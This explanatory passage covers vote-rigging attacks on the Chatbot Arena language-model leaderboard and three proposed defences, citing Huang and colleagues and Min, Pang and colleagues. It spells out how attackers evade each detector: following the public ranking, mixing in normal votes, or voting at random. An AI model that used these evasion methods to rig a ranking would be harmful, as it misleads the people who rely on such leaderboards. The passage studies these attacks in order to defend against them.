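The test caught simulated attackers who voted at random whenever their favoured model was absent, but attackers who followed the public ranking in those cases easily avoided it. The test flags only improbable votes, so it can never catch somebody who always makes the most probable choice, even if they do so mechanically. Chatbot Arena's statement that it knew of no manipulation is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

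To catch attackers who follow the ranking, Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered ratings. The platform then checks whether a user's votes fit the altered ratings better than the true ones, using the ratio

Λ = (probability of the votes under the altered ratings)/(probability under the true ratings)

This test is clever because the site hides the models' names until users have voted, so honest users cannot easily follow the altered ranking. Altering the ratings more makes attackers easier to detect but makes the public ranking less accurate. The test would also flag a lone attacker as readily as a member of a group.

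Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested three defences on about 1.7 million past votes. The simplest suspends users who make the same choice many times in a row. It targets attackers who always abstain or declare a tie when their favoured model is absent. Even with a limit of 100 identical choices in a row, it removed 80% of the ranking places that abstaining attackers gained. Attackers can evade it by choosing at random instead.

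Min and colleagues then tried Huang and colleagues' original test. It worked against attackers who chose at random and against a more effective attack that uses every comparison, including those without the favoured model, to improve that model's rank. But when attackers using the more effective method cast about 20% of their votes normally, detection accuracy fell to 20%, while their gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. Another version of the attack, which needs only the public ratings, was hard to detect even without normal votes mixed in.

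The third defence judges votes instead of users, so spreading them over many accounts does not help an attacker. It discards a vote if the past ratings gave the losing model more than a certain chance of winning. These are the places that a favoured model still gained with a lenient limit of 90% and a strict limit of 70%:

| How the attacker votes | Gain with a 90% limit | Gain with a 70% limit |
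|---|---|---|
| Only when the favoured model appears | 5 | 3 |
| In every comparison, using public ratings | 9 | 7 |
| In every comparison, using all past votes | 10 | 6 |

Even the strict limit left the more effective attacks with most of their gains, and it would discard many honest votes. Suppose model A beats model B 75% of the time, and honest users cast 1,000 votes on the pair. The strict filter would keep the 750 votes for A and discard the 250 for B, so B would appear never to win. If B's developer then improved it to match A, the filter would discard the roughly 500 honest votes B would now receive, as long as it still relied on the old ratings.
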